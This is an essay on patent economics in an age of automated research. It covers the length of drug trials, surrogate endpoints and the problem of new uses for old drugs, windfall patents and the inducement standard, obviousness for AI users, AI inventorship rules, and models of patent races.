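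To estimate the survival lost to missing research, the economists asked how patients would have fared if survival from other cancers had improved between 1973 and 2003 as it did for blood cancers. On average, five-year survival would have been 13.2 percentage points higher, adding about 1.07 years of life per patient. For Americans diagnosed in 2003 alone, the loss is 890,000 years of life, worth $89 billion at $100,000 a year, with a 95% interval of $7 billion to $172 billion. This estimate covers the total value of quicker trials, which includes getting the same drugs sooner as well as avoiding the harm from firms' distorted choices.

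How much of this is due to patents is unknown. Williams (2019) wrote on a slide in *What inventions are we missing?* that the estimates "cannot speak directly to patents". A firm that discounts the future at 10% a year values a dollar of profit at 56 cents if it arrives in six years and 32 cents if it arrives in 12, so long trials would deter such a firm even if patents lasted forever. The table above suggests that both discounting and patent expiry matter for an 18-year trial, but that since 1984 discounting has probably mattered more for trials of moderate length, because the extension cancels most of the difference in exclusivity.

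### Quicker ways to show that a drug works

A longer patent would only make up for patent time lost during trials, while a quicker trial would also help an impatient firm. But finding a reliable surrogate can take decades. Most heart drugs reached the market on evidence that they lowered blood pressure or cholesterol. Doctors learned that these measures predict heart disease through the Framingham Heart Study, a federally funded project that followed people for decades. Budish and colleagues point out that no single firm would pay for such a study, because its rivals would benefit just as much.

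The time saved can also be modest. *Estimation of Study Time Reduction Using Surrogate End Points*, a study by researchers at Oregon Health & Science University, examined cancer drugs approved between 2006 and 2017. It estimated that measuring how long a cancer takes to get worse, instead of how long patients live, shortens a trial by 11 months on average, according to the medical news site the limbic. Most cancer drugs treat advanced disease, where survival trials are already short, so the saving could be much larger in early disease.

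*Surrogate endpoints in oncology* raises the further possibility that firms will use a quick measure to test drugs in healthier patients, who make up a larger market, and so lose the time it saves. Testing drugs in these patients is a gain if the measure is valid, because the cancer study found too little research on them. If the measure isn't valid, they take a drug for years without living any longer.

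Automated research may quickly find candidate surrogate measurements in medical records, but showing that changing one of them changes how long patients live would still take another long trial.

### New uses for old drugs

Metformin, a diabetes drug, has been available as a cheap generic in the United States since 2002. Researchers later found hints that it might prevent or treat cancer, but no company would pay for a trial large enough to find out. A company could patent the new use, but it could not stop doctors from prescribing the generic for cancer, because generic makers sell the pill for its older uses and nobody can see what each patient takes it for. Patients would be the ones clearly infringing the patent. In *Solving the Problem of New Uses* (2013), the legal scholar Roin called the lack of incentives for such research "one of the most dramatic public-policy failures in biomedical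 research".

The 2025 study tested how much this matters. Until generics arrive, the original maker is the only seller and profits from every use of its drug. Afterwards, its right to a new use is worthless. The 990 drugs in the sample won approval for 511 new uses, about 95% of them before exclusivity ended. Ten years before exclusivity ended, 7% of drugs gained a new use that year. After it ended, almost none did. Publicly funded papers about the drugs continued at the same pace, so scientists had not lost interest.

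Budish and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that firms had run out of ideas by then or had deliberately finished every worthwhile trial in time. First, approvals of pills that combine an old drug with another one, which a firm can still protect from copying, more than doubled in the year exclusivity ended. Second, drugs that happened to have longer patents gained more new uses, about 0.02 for each extra year, or 3.8% of the average. That is the most direct estimate yet of how research responds to longer protection, and it is well above the 1.5% at which an extra year was worthwhile in the earlier example.

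The estimate assumes that a drug's testing time is unrelated to how many other uses it might have. That may not hold for cancer drugs, which often have short trials and, if they work on one tumour, may well work on others. Lilly's Gemzar won approval for pancreatic cancer and then for lung, breast and ovarian cancer. If testing time and other uses are linked in this way, the estimate would overstate how productive longer patents are, and the main calculation adjusts only for the year of approval. The sharp drop when exclusivity ends does not depend on the assumption, so it is the stronger result.

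The economists estimate that 200 to 800 uses are missing, worth $100 billion to $400 billion a year. These totals apply the 0.02 figure to another five to 20 years of protection for about 2,000 drugs and value each new use at $0.5 billion a year, so they indicate a rough scale at best. AI systems that search for new uses will probably widen the gap, because they make it easier to identify possible uses, such as metformin for cancer, without lowering the cost of the trials.

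### Paying for the trial when the idea is free

An exclusive right would be useful for metformin even though the idea cost almost nothing, because someone has to pay for the trial. *AI-Generated Inventions* supports the same argument with evidence from before and after the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980. Companies seldom licensed government patents before the Act, which let universities and public laboratories patent federally funded inventions and license them to a single company. University patenting and licensing income rose afterward.

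The rise in income is weaker evidence for the commercialisation argument than it looks. An invention that everyone uses for free brings in no licence fees, so income can grow without any more inventions reaching the public. The drug study is better evidence because it follows the same drugs before and after their protection stops working.

The argument fails where bringing an idea to market is also cheap. *AI-Generated Inventions* concedes that if a product needs no further investment, competing firms will adopt it at once and consumers will get the whole benefit. A patent then only raises the price, and the windfall objection applies most clearly. Methods for training AI models are close to this case, so commercialisation costs give almost no reason for long exclusive rights in the race among AI developers.

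The remaining reason to grant a patent is that the inventor may otherwise keep the method secret. But a patent would probably not persuade an AI developer to publish, because rivals could use the method inside their own data centres without the owner being able to tell. Budish and colleagues describe the same difficulty with patents on manufacturing processes.

### Tying the reward to the time to market

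Patents pay for drug trials only indirectly. A patent goes to whoever files first, and longer trials leave less of its term once the drug is on sale. In 2014 Roin proposed giving longer protection to inventions that take longer to reach the market. Regulators already record when a drug's trials end, so firms would find it hard to misreport the time.

The 2015 cancer study formalizes the argument. An extra year of protection does less harm for a slow invention than for a fast one, because the high prices come later and because fewer slow inventions would exist without the extra year. It also brings more benefit, because a firm that is only just willing to wait 15 years for its profits must expect large ones, and very profitable drugs tend to be very useful. Under the study's assumptions, the best policy gives slower inventions more years of sales, whereas a fixed term from filing gives them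 fewer. The result can fail without the assumption that each extra year brings in about as many new inventions as the last. The model also leaves out any effect on later inventors.

Suppose the law gave an invention five years of exclusive sales from the day it went on sale, plus nine months for each year between filing and that day. A drug that took 12 years to reach the market would get 14 years, one that took six would get nine and a half, and a software program that went on sale at once would get five. A patent without any extension gives them eight, 14 and 20 years. If AI shortened trials, the exclusive period would shrink automatically, and nobody would have to decide whether a machine made the invention. Firms would have little reason to drag out trials, since a year's delay would postpone all their profits and add only nine months of exclusive sales.

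Protection that starts when a product reaches the market already exists in a simple form, regulatory exclusivity, which runs from approval. Budish and colleagues show that, under the same assumptions, a well-chosen term that starts at the date of sale is better than any fixed term that starts at filing. They would give every new drug something like the 12 years that biological drugs get, though their model does not determine how many years are best. International rules require 20-year patents, so a country could use such a scheme to lengthen protection for drugs that are slow to reach the market but not to shorten it for software.

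Regulatory exclusivity would not solve the problem for metformin. American law already gives three years of exclusivity for a new use, but the regulator can still approve generics for the old uses, and pharmacists can dispense them for the new one. Regulatory exclusivity also doesn't stop a rival from running its own trials on a different compound, and AI makes such compounds easier to find. Where exclusivity cannot work, governments can pay for the trial directly, as they did for most of the longest cancer trials. Public funding also helps when a firm is too impatient to run a long trial, whatever the length of its patent.

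### Whether better predictions mean fewer trials

AI could also change how many trials firms run, even if each one takes as long as before. In *Superhuman science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl model innovation as a costly, multi-stage search through many candidates. They find that better predictions can increase or decrease the demand for later testing, depending on the type of innovation.

Suppose a firm has 100 compounds, each with a 5% chance of working, and each test costs $1 million. If a success is worth $15 million, a test returns $750,000 on average, so the firm tests nothing. An AI system then identifies 20 compounds with a 20% chance each, leaving the other 80 with a 1.25% chance each. Testing one of the 20 returns $3 million on average, so the firm tests those 20. If a success is worth $30 million instead, the firm would test all 100 compounds without the AI system's predictions.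 With them, it tests only the 20 stronger compounds, because testing one of the others returns just $375,000 on average. It finds four drugs on average instead of five, but its expected profit doubles from $50 million to $100 million.

Prediction therefore leads firms to run more trials where testing used to be not worthwhile, and fewer where they were already testing everything. The increase probably applies to rare and poorly understood diseases. If more trials then compete for the same patients, each could take longer to fill, leaving less time on the patent.

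Jayatunga and colleagues found that by the end of 2023, 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed phase I, the first small safety trials, well above the usual rate. In phase II, which first tests whether a drug works, four of ten succeeded, which is about normal. AI seems to have become good at designing molecules that people can tolerate, and no better than chemists at predicting which ones will work, though ten trials are far too few to be sure. A higher pass rate in phase I also sends more compounds into phase II, where testing costs more.

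The best-known recent result comes from a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the drug's biological target and its molecule. In the 71-patient trial, published in June 2025, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. Each group had only about 18 patients, and the trial mainly tested safety. Insilico says it took about 18 months to get from the target to a compound ready for safety studies. It was testing the drug in people by early 2022, so the trial results were published more than three years later, about twice as long as it took to find the compound.

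A higher success rate would reduce the exclusivity a firm needs, even if trials got no faster. The $60 million drug in the previous section needed 12 years of sales to break even because it had a 50% chance of success. With a 60% chance, it would need 10 years.

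## Inventions that would have been made without a patent

Shortening the patent term cuts the reward for every invention, including those that would not be made for a smaller reward. A patent office can instead refuse some patents, and the best reason to refuse one is that the invention would have been made without it. In 1966, in *Graham v. John Deere*, the US Supreme Court wrote that patents are for inventions that "would not be disclosed or devised but for the inducement of a patent". Lawyers call this the inducement standard. Society loses nothing when the office refuses a patent on an invention that fails this standard, and buyers avoid up to 20 years of monopoly prices.

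Courts have often quoted the sentence but rarely applied it, mainly because nobody can observe what would have happened without the patent. Abramowicz and Duffy (2011), in *The Inducement Standard of Patentability*, tried to make it workable. Almost every invention would eventually be made without a patent, so a literal reading would leave almost nothing to patent. They therefore ask how much sooner the patent makes the invention arrive. Society gains outright if the patent brings the invention forward by 20 years or more, because the patent expires before the invention would otherwise have existed. If it brings the invention forward by only a month, buyers pay monopoly prices for almost 20 years and get almost nothing in return. The invention counts as having arrived when people can use the product, not when someone patents a paper description of something that nobody can yet build.

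Judge Richard Posner tried to apply the standard in 1983 to a socket wrench that releases its socket at the push of a button. He would have struck down the patent, reasoning that the parts were well known and somebody would soon have put them together. But the closest earlier patent dated from 1928, and nobody had combined the parts in the 35 years that followed. The full court overturned the ruling.

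### How much sooner a patent brings an invention

Abramowicz and Duffy assume that inventors compete so hard that somebody makes an invention as soon as the reward covers its cost. Without a patent, the reward is the profit from a two-year head start. With one, it is 20 years of profit. At 6% interest, and with the market growing by 4% a year, the patent is worth about 8.4 times as much as the head start. An inventor who expects a patent can therefore go ahead while the cost is still 8.4 times too high for anyone else, and the patent speeds up the invention by however long the cost takes to fall that far relative to the market:

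years gained = ln(R) ÷ (g + d)

R is the value of the patent divided by the value of the head start, g is the growth rate of the market, and d is the rate at which the cost of inventing falls. Both rates are continuous, so d is about 0.06 if the cost falls 6% a year, 0.22 if it falls 20% and 3.0 if it falls 95%.

| Yearly fall in the cost of inventing | Years gained, two-year head start | Years gained, five-year head start |
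|---|---|---|
| None | about 50 | about 30 |
| 6% | 20 | 12 |
| 20% | 8 | 5 |
| 95% | under 1 | under 1 |

The two-year column and the 12 years in the five-year column are Abramowicz and Duffy's results, and the rest of the five-year column follows from the formula. The patent makes little difference when costs fall quickly, because everyone can soon afford to invent.

Automated research moves some inventions towards the bottom row. On the TasteVal trend, the computing an AI model needs to reach a given result halves every three months, or falls by 94% a year. If the whole cost of an invention fell that fast, a 20-year patent would bring it forward by about nine months. Even if the cost halved only every 15 months, the patent would bring it forward by less than four years. Drugs stay much nearer the top row because of the cost of trials.

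A single large drop in cost has a similar effect. Suppose 200 ideas would each earn $1 million a year, and the cheapest costs $1 million to develop, the next $2 million, and so on up to $200 million. Ignoring interest, firms with a two-year head start would pursue two of them without patents and 20 with 20-year patents. If automated research then cuts every cost by 90%, those 20 ideas cost $2 million or less each and would be made without patents, including the 18 that used to depend on them. The other 180 now cost up to $20 million each and are worth pursuing only with a patent. Halving the patent term for all 200 would lose the 100 most expensive ideas, while refusing patents on the 20 cheapest would lose none.

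### Windfalls and the cost of the machine

In a June 2026 paper, de Rassenfosse argues that the dispute over whether a machine can be an inventor has distracted lawyers from windfall patents, which shut people out of ideas they would have had anyway. De Rassenfosse wants governments to decide first whether to encourage AI-generated inventions through patents at all, and if so, how to keep the incentive in industries such as pharmaceuticals.

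The main reply is that somebody has to pay for the machine, so *AI-Generated Inventions* counts the machine and its output as one "mega invention". If each result costs almost nothing, an examiner who looked at the results one by one would refuse them all, and nobody could recover the cost of the machine. The article leaves open whether a patent on the machine alone would be enough.

The reply works best for a company that builds its own system and sells only what the system invents. A drug-discovery firm that spends $200 million on such a system can recover the money only from the system's inventions. The article assumes this arrangement, in which one firm controls both the system and its inventions.

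Suppose instead that a firm pays $5,000 to rent a general-purpose model and finds an idea that earns $1 million a year. A two-year head start brings in $2 million, 400 times the fee. A 20-year patent would add $18 million, but none of that would reach the model's developer, which charges $5,000 either way. Patents could still help the developer indirectly, because customers who expect patents may run more searches. But competition limits what developers can charge for a search, and most of their customers never apply for a patent. So for rented models, the model's cost is a weak argument for patenting its output.

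Disclosure is a better argument for the renter's patent. The Supreme Court's sentence covers inventions that nobody would have *disclosed* without a patent, as well as those nobody would have made. A renter with no factory must sell the idea to a manufacturer, who could take it without paying once the renter explains it, unless a patent protects it. *AI-Generated Inventions* cites evidence that firms licensed inventions sooner once the United States began publishing applications before granting patents. But the argument doesn't apply to firms that use their own discoveries, and only about 12 to 16% of American patents ever change owners.

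### Raising the bar for what is obvious

The non-obviousness rule could separate the 20 cheap ideas from the 180 expensive ones. It asks whether an invention would be obvious to an imaginary person of ordinary skill, who knows all the relevant earlier work but has only ordinary creativity. *AI-Generated Inventions* argues that examiners will eventually have to assume that this person uses AI. Today, a chip designer who uses a neural network to reach a design beyond the skill of ordinary colleagues may get a patent. Once most designers use neural networks, an ordinary designer could reach the same design, so it would count as obvious.

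The imaginary person would also draw on more sources. Examiners now consider only earlier work that is from the inventor's own field or closely related to the problem, because a human inventor would probably look no further. An AI system can search work from every field. Patents would become harder to get for all inventors in the field, including those who do not use AI.

In a 2019 article, the legal scholar Ryan Abbott concluded that such a test could make "everything obvious". Critics replied that AI works only within limits that people set. That reply is less convincing now that AI systems design their own experiments, but the evidence does not yet support Abbott's conclusion either. The stronger TasteVal submissions mostly recombined published components, and the two models in Epoch AI's test could not match a training method that people had already invented. Examiners could reasonably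 treat many new combinations of known parts as obvious to an AI user and still grant patents on ideas like that training method.

Defining an ordinary AI system is harder than defining an ordinary engineer. One engineer's discovery does not suggest that any competent engineer would have made it, because people differ. But thousands of customers can rent the same model, and if it found the invention for one of them, it could probably have found it for the others. An examiner could test this by giving the problem to a model that was on sale when the applicant filed. But the examiner already knows the answer, and stating the problem well gives part of it away. In TasteVal, withholding the scoring method roughly halved a model's efficiency, though this was measured on only four tasks. The result also depends on how much computing the examiner buys.

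The inducement standard suggests a limit on that spending. Abramowicz and Duffy want to define ordinary skill partly by cost, so that an invention is obvious if a competent person could expect to find it for less than the inventor would earn from a head start. In the 200-idea example, that limit is $2 million. Examiners would still have to estimate the head start, which may be short in software and much longer where copying requires a new factory.

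The problem is worse when a model is not on sale. OpenAI's mathematical results came from an internal model that no ordinary inventor could rent. If a developer used such a model to find a new battery material, the material would be non-obvious on the filing date, even if a model on general sale could find it six months later. The patent would pass today's test but fail the inducement standard. A developer with a short lead in AI could therefore gain 20-year rights over inventions that others would soon have made.

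Abramowicz and Duffy offer a partial remedy. Judges treat a long-felt need as a sign that an invention was difficult, because others presumably tried and failed. Abramowicz and Duffy would have them treat a sudden fall in the cost of inventing as evidence that an invention was obvious. If somebody solves a 30-year-old problem a month after a powerful new model appears, the model probably explains the timing. They would also treat an invention as more likely to be obvious if a rival reached the same result at about the same time without wanting a patent. Neither fact would settle a case alone, but both are easier to establish than the abilities of a hypothetical AI user.

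A stricter test could do harm in medicine. Examiners judge how hard the idea was to find, while the case for drug patents rests largely on the cost of trials. If an AI system can list every promising compound for a disease, all of them may become obvious, and no firm will pay for the trials. Published lists could have the same effect, since a firm can publish machine-written descriptions of compounds to stop rivals from patenting them. Abramowicz and Duffy's version of the standard avoids this because it depends on whether the patent makes the finished drug available sooner. Under the present test, drug makers would have to rely on regulatory exclusivity instead of patents. *AI-Generated Inventions* suggests that governments could auction the right to develop each known compound, as they auction radio frequencies, but does not work out the details.

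### What examiners have time to check

Any screen depends on the people who apply it. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) had 8,944 examiners at the end of fiscal year 2024, according to *Intellectual Property* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office. In January 2025 about 838,000 applications were waiting for a first decision, or about 94 for each examiner.

The office has since reduced the queue. GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, published in November 2026, reports a queue of 756,000 in August 2026, but the average wait for a final decision had grown by 11% since January 2025. The office gave examiners more applications to review, cut their training and expanded its use of AI search tools. Its goal is a queue of under 599,000, a level last seen in 2020, and the auditors think the office is unlikely to reach it before 2031 unless fewer examiners leave. The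 share of examiners leaving each year rose from 2.9% in fiscal 2020 to 7.6% in fiscal 2025. The examiners' union and former officials, among others, told the auditors that the heavier workload could keep that share high.

The office is more optimistic. USPTO (2026) announced in April that, so far that fiscal year, examiners had issued more first decisions than the office had received new applications, for the first time in nearly a decade. But the margin is thin. The office received about 650,000 applications in fiscal 2021. If automated research raised filings by 10% from that level, about 100,000 more would arrive in 19 months. The office shortened its queue by only 82,000 in the 19 months between January 2025 and August 2026.

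Graham (2026), in *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*, reports that Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, said AI agents could help examiners shorten a review to one year. *AI-Generated Inventions* gives two reasons to doubt this. The office would need tools as good as those of the best-equipped applicants, and the law may require a person to take part in each decision. Accuracy also matters more than speed here, because the windfalls would grow if agents helped examiners approve cheap inventions faster.

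Nobody knows how many patent applications already come from automated research. American Action Forum's *Is AI an Inventor Under Patent Law* describes three categories that the USPTO uses: advances in AI itself, uses of AI in another field, and inventions that AI makes without human input. Esfandiari (2026), in *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time*, covers a yearly count of patents on AI by the data company IFI CLAIMS. Such a count includes a new way of training models even if people devised it, but not a glue that an AI system discovered. The 100,000 grants are therefore some indication of competition in AI technology, but they don't show how many inventions AI has made.

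### Who counts as the inventor

In practice, inventorship law excludes very few AI-generated inventions from patent protection, even though the United States, Britain, the European Patent Office and China all require the inventor to be human.

In 2022 a US appeals court ruled, in the case of the AI system DABUS, that a machine cannot be an inventor. In February 2024 the USPTO told examiners to use the test for joint inventors on AI-assisted inventions, asking whether a person had contributed significantly. *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) withdrew that advice in November 2025 because an AI system cannot legally be a joint inventor. The office now treats AI as a tool and applies the same standard whether or not the inventor used it. A person must still have conceived the invention. The patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) point out that the administration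 had changed but the case law had not, and that examiners are now under instructions to lean towards granting patents.

According to the law firm Dinsmore's summary, *Revised Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (Implements Executive Order 14179)*, the office also presumes that the people an applicant names are the real inventors. An applicant who named an AI system as an inventor abroad cannot do so in the United States, even when the American application builds on the foreign one.

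Britain's Court of Appeal rejected the AI system DABUS as an inventor in 2021, and the Supreme Court agreed in 2023. Shchetynin, Usta and Khan (2026), in *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions*, report that China refused the DABUS application on the same ground. The EPO checks that the named inventor is human, but not whether that person made the invention. In most countries, applicants do not have to explain how they made an invention. A false name therefore matters mainly if a competitor later challenges the patent in court and shows that the named person contributed nothing.

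These rules stop an applicant who openly names a machine as the inventor, but do little to stop one who leaves the machine out. They also give firms a reason to keep vague records of what the AI system did, since honest records put a firm more at risk. *AI Is Inventing Molecules*, published in August 2026 by the patent law firm Sterne Kessler, calls the American position a "structural trap" because it treats AI as a laboratory tool even where AI supplied the idea. In one of its examples, an AI system searched about 24,000 approved drug products for a treatment for a rare disease and picked adalimumab. A patient for whom other treatments had failed then went into long-term remission. The firm wants owners to be able to file without naming any inventor, a change that would also suit its clients.

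A more basic problem is that inventorship depends on who had the idea, regardless of how much the invention cost to develop, and the windfall depends on that cost. Someone who conceives an invention in an afternoon with a rented model can patent it. A company that lets an AI system choose a compound and then spends $80 million on trials may lose its patent in court.

### Separate rules for machine-made inventions

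Some scholars propose a separate legal right for AI-generated inventions, with its own length and strength. In theory that is the best answer, because invention costs differ so much. A new right not called a patent might also avoid the 20-year minimum in the TRIPS agreement, just as the European Union's separate protection for databases has so far survived challenges under the same agreement.

The main objection, as with a shorter patent term, is that applicants would relabel their inventions. This would be easier than it was with business methods in 2000, because an examiner can tell from an application whether it describes a business method, but not whether a person or a machine found a chemical formula. *AI-Generated Inventions* recommends a duty to disclose the use of AI, which would help researchers count such inventions. But if disclosure also reduced applicants' patent protection,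 many would understate the machine's role.

The article also proposes a voluntary scheme, which companies would have no reason to evade. A company could ask the patent office to certify that its system reliably produces new and non-obvious inventions. The office would then grant patents on the system's output without examining each one, apart from random checks. In return, these patents could have shorter terms, or their owners could be required to license them on fair terms. Companies could still send their best inventions through ordinary examination, so examiners would not need to define AI or prove who had used it.

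Certification would save examiners' time, but it is hard to combine with a stricter test of obviousness. Once anyone can rent the certified system, whatever it reliably produces is obvious to an ordinary user, so the patent office should stop granting patents on it. The scheme therefore suits private systems better than rented ones. The article also acknowledges that certification would probably help companies build very large collections of patents, which can discourage rivals from developing new products.

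### Asking for more than an idea

Governments could instead demand more work before granting a patent, whether a person or a machine had the idea. The USPTO did something like this with DNA. In the 1990s, new sequencing machines let applicants file claims on huge numbers of gene fragments, and the office estimated that one examiner would need over 90 years to get through them. It later won a stricter rule requiring applicants to say what the gene did, which took much more work than sequencing a fragment.

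Klein (2024), in *Patent policy, invention and innovation in the theory of Schumpeterian growth*, models a general version of that rule, in which a firm that makes an invention learns what it would cost to develop and must complete a set share of that development to get a patent. Between 40 and 60% of patented inventions never reach commercial use, and some owners hold the patents only to block competitors or collect licence fees.

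Suppose full development costs $9 million, a patent brings in $2 million in licence fees, and selling the product brings in another $8 million. If the firm must complete 10% of development before it can get the patent, the patent costs $900,000 and leaves a profit of $1.1 million. Finishing the product would cost a further $8.1 million and earn only $8 million, so the firm stops at the patent. If the required share is 30%, stopping at the patent would cost $2.7 million and lose money, so the firm finishes the product and makes a profit of $1 million. This is $100,000 less than it earns under the 10% requirement, which slightly weakens its incentive to invent.

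Klein fits the model to American data and finds that a stricter requirement lowers the rate of invention but raises the number of new products, economic growth and welfare. The result depends on the share of inventions that go unused because their owners prefer licence fees, and cheaper invention would probably increase that share. However, the model does not include automated research, and it assumes that the cost of developing an idea does not depend on how the firm found it.

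The effect would differ by field. In software, AI systems can often build a working program almost as easily as they can describe one, so requiring a prototype would exclude very little. For new materials and machines, which somebody has to make and test, it would exclude many ideas that exist only on paper. For drugs, it is reasonable to require laboratory results, but requiring results from patients would delay filing until after trials have started, when a published trial plan can already prevent the firm from getting a patent.

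## What happens in a patent race when discovery is fast

When an idea is cheap to find, an inventor is rarely alone in looking for it. A firm that rents an AI model to search for a new compound can expect competitors to rent the same model for the same search, and only one of them can have the patent. (The companies that build AI models also race each other, but mostly without patents.)

Suppose a patent is worth $100 million, any firm can join the race for it for $20 million, and every entrant is certain to make the invention, so luck decides which of them files first. With five firms in the race, each has a one-in-five chance of winning, which is worth $20 million and just covers the cost of entering. A sixth firm would expect a loss, so it stays out. Together, the five firms spend $100 million to win $100 million. Economists call this rent dissipation, because the firms' combined spending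 uses up the value of the prize.

If automated research cuts the entry cost to $2 million, fifty firms enter and still spend $100 million in total. One firm would have been enough in either case, so wasted spending rises from $80 million to $98 million. If the invention is also worth $100 million to society, cheaper research leaves society no better off.

This result depends on free entry. If only five firms had the data or laboratories to take part, they would spend $10 million after the fall in cost, leaving $90 million of the value. Costs that only the winner has to cover also reduce spending on the race. A drug that will earn $100 million but needs $80 million of trials after it is patented is worth only $20 million to the winner, so firms will not spend more than about $20 million in total pursuing it.

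### Races that luck decides

Real inventors do not know when they will succeed. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled a race in which discovery comes at random, and the economists Dasgupta and Stiglitz, and Lee and Wilde, published related models a year later. In the simplest version, each firm has the same constant chance of success at every moment, however long it has been looking. If a firm's arrival rate λ is 0.2 a year, it would take five years on average to succeed alone. With n firms working independently, the first discovery arrives after 1/(nλ) years on average. The firm that makes it wins a prize V, and the others get nothing. If r is the yearly discount rate, each firm expects, before costs,

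λV ÷ (r + nλ)

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, build their analysis on this formula. Multiplying it by n gives the expected value of the whole race. If V is also the invention's value to society, the last firm to join adds the difference between the value of a race with n firms and a race with n − 1:

λrV ÷ [(r + nλ)(r + (n − 1)λ)]

Suppose five firms race for $100 million, the discount rate is 5%, and each firm's discovery rate λ is 0.2 per year. The fifth firm expects to win about $19 million but adds only about $1.1 million in social value, because it just shortens the average wait for the discovery from 15 months to 12. The other $18 million comes out of its four rivals' expected winnings, an effect called business stealing.

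If automated research raises λ to 2, a firm working alone would succeed in six months on average. The fifth firm expects a reward of about $20 million but contributes only about $0.12 million, because it brings the invention forward by just nine days. Its reward is 161 times its contribution, up from 17 times in the slow race. In general the ratio is 1 + (n − 1)λ/r, so it rises almost in proportion to the speed of discovery.

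The table adds a cost of entry, which each firm pays at the start. Firms enter as long as they expect to cover it.

| Entry cost | Average time for one firm alone | Firms that enter | Best number for society | Value left with free entry | Value left with the best number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 5 years | 19 | 2 | $4 million | $79 million |
| $5 million | 6 months | 19 | 1 | $5 million | $93 million |
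| $0.5 million | 6 months | 199 | 2 | $0.5 million | $98 million |

Faster discovery hardly changes how many firms enter the race, but it reduces the number that would be best for society. Cheaper entry then brings in ten times as many firms, which use up almost all of the invention's value.

In Loury's full model, firms also choose how much to spend. More competitors always bring the first discovery sooner, even though each spends less. But every firm spends more than would be best for the group, because it ignores how its spending lowers the others' chances of winning.

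### Paying by the hour

In Loury's model, firms pay the whole cost at the outset. In Lee and Wilde's, they pay as they go and stop when one of them wins, which is closer to renting an AI model by the hour. Having many firms in the race wastes much less under Lee and Wilde's assumption. Five firms that search for one year spend about as much as one firm that searches for five, and society gets the invention four years earlier.

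This assumes that the losers find out at once, but the winner's application normally stays secret for 18 months. In the slow race, each loser has a 26% chance of finishing the same work in that time. In the fast race the chance is 95%, so nearly all the losers pay for the whole search anyway. Prompt publication of results would save more money in a fast race than in a slow one, although a firm that wants to patent its follow-up work has reasons not to publish promptly.

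### When extra racers are worth having

These examples assume that the prize equals the invention's value to society, but Bryan and Williams report estimates that society's return is typically at least double the firm's. Doubling the fifth firm's contribution in the slow race brings it to $2.2 million, still far below its expected reward of $19 million. To justify the fifth firm's reward, the invention would have to be worth 17 times the prize to society in the slow race and 161 times in the fast race. The preventive medicine described earlier was worth ten times its maker's profit, so a few inventions might come near 17 times, but hardly any would reach 161. This is compatible with the high average returns that Bryan and Williams report, because those averages cover all research, much of which faces no close rival.

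A more serious objection is that rivals may try different approaches. The economics blog IPdigit quotes the economist Suzanne Scotchmer, who argued that races can make success more likely when inventors have different ideas for solving a problem. If each approach has a 40% chance of working, there is a 92% chance that at least one of five firms with independent approaches succeeds. The fifth approach adds about five percentage points, or $5 million for a $100 million invention, which is much more than the value of nine days saved. If all five firms take the same approach, they succeed or fail together, and the fifth adds nothing to the chance of success.

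Automated research could make the approaches in a race more varied or less. It makes trying an unusual approach cheaper, but firms that give the same rented model the same problem will probably get similar suggestions. The benefit of having many firms in the race then depends on how much their data, experiments and instructions differ.

A race can also reveal which firm is better at research. Judd, Schmedders and Yeltekin (2002), in *Optimal Rules for Patent Races*, simulated a race between two firms through several stages, with a planner who chooses the size of the prize and the stage at which one firm gets the patent. When the firms had similar costs, it was best to award the patent early to avoid duplicated effort. When one firm was much less efficient and the planner could not tell which, a longer race was useful because a weak firm is less likely to win several stages by luck. A longer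 race also helped when large prizes were costly, for instance because they led to high monopoly prices. Competition could then provide some of the motivation.

If firms rent the same AI systems, they should differ less in how efficiently they search, so a planner will learn less about them from a long race. That favours granting a patent early, on the idea itself, at least where finding the idea is the routine part. Early patents conflict with the proposals to require a working product first, because the later a patent is granted, the more work the losing firms will have duplicated.

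### Races that end early

In the random-arrival models, past effort doesn't improve a firm's chance of success, so no firm is ever ahead. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues studied races in which past effort does help, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*. In their first model, one of two firms starts slightly earlier, each firm's chance of discovery grows with the time it has spent, and the race is profitable for one firm but not for two. The early starter will always be the first to reach the point where carrying on is worthwhile even against a rival. The later firm can see that it will have to quit then, so it quits at once. Even a tiny head start is enough to make the later firm quit, although that firm could have won by luck if it had stayed in.

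If only one firm pays for research, no work is duplicated. But this happens only if the leader can be sure of staying ahead. In a second model, an invention takes two steps, and a firm that is behind can overtake the leader by completing the first step sooner.

Suppose a patent worth $100 million takes two steps to win, each step takes a firm one year on average, and research costs each firm $40 million a year. At a 5% discount rate, a firm alone on the second step expects to make $57 million, and two firms on that step expect to make $29 million each. Both firms start the race, because each expects to make about $8 million from it. Once one completes the first step, the other would have to spend about $40 million to reach a position worth $29 million, so it gives up and leaves the leader to work on the second step alone.

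Other models differ on how strong this effect is. Judd and colleagues report that in models by Harris and Vickers, a firm that falls slightly behind cuts its research sharply and usually loses. They also cite a model by Doraszelski in which a small lead has no such effect, so the result depends on how experience builds up.

Fast discovery probably makes firms less likely to withdraw early. Fudenberg and colleagues found that firms keep competing if they can observe each other's work only after a delay, but that the leader drives the other out as the delay shrinks. Automated research shortens the race but not the 18 months for which patent applications stay secret, so a firm may finish before it learns that it was behind. Experience also counts for less if a new rented model can repeat months of a competitor's work in a few days. Experience will matter more where firms build up private laboratory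 data that no model can reproduce.

### How often inventors race

Economists had theories of patent races for decades before they had a good way to count the races. Thompson and Kuhn counted them using the period when patent applications are secret. If two firms file for the same invention during that period without knowing about each other, the patent office's records later show the overlap. According to Thompson's summary on IPWatchdog, *How Patent Races Impact Innovation*, 10 to 11% of patents came from such races. The share was 16% in computing, 13% in communications and 5% in biotechnology.

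Thompson suggests reasons other than quick, cheap discovery for why races appear more common in computing than in biotechnology. Patents are usually weaker in computing, and a biotechnology firm may buy a competitor or leave a field to avoid paying for expensive trials and ending up without a patent. The method also counts only close finishes, so it misses races in which the other firms gave up early or were still working when the winner's application became public.

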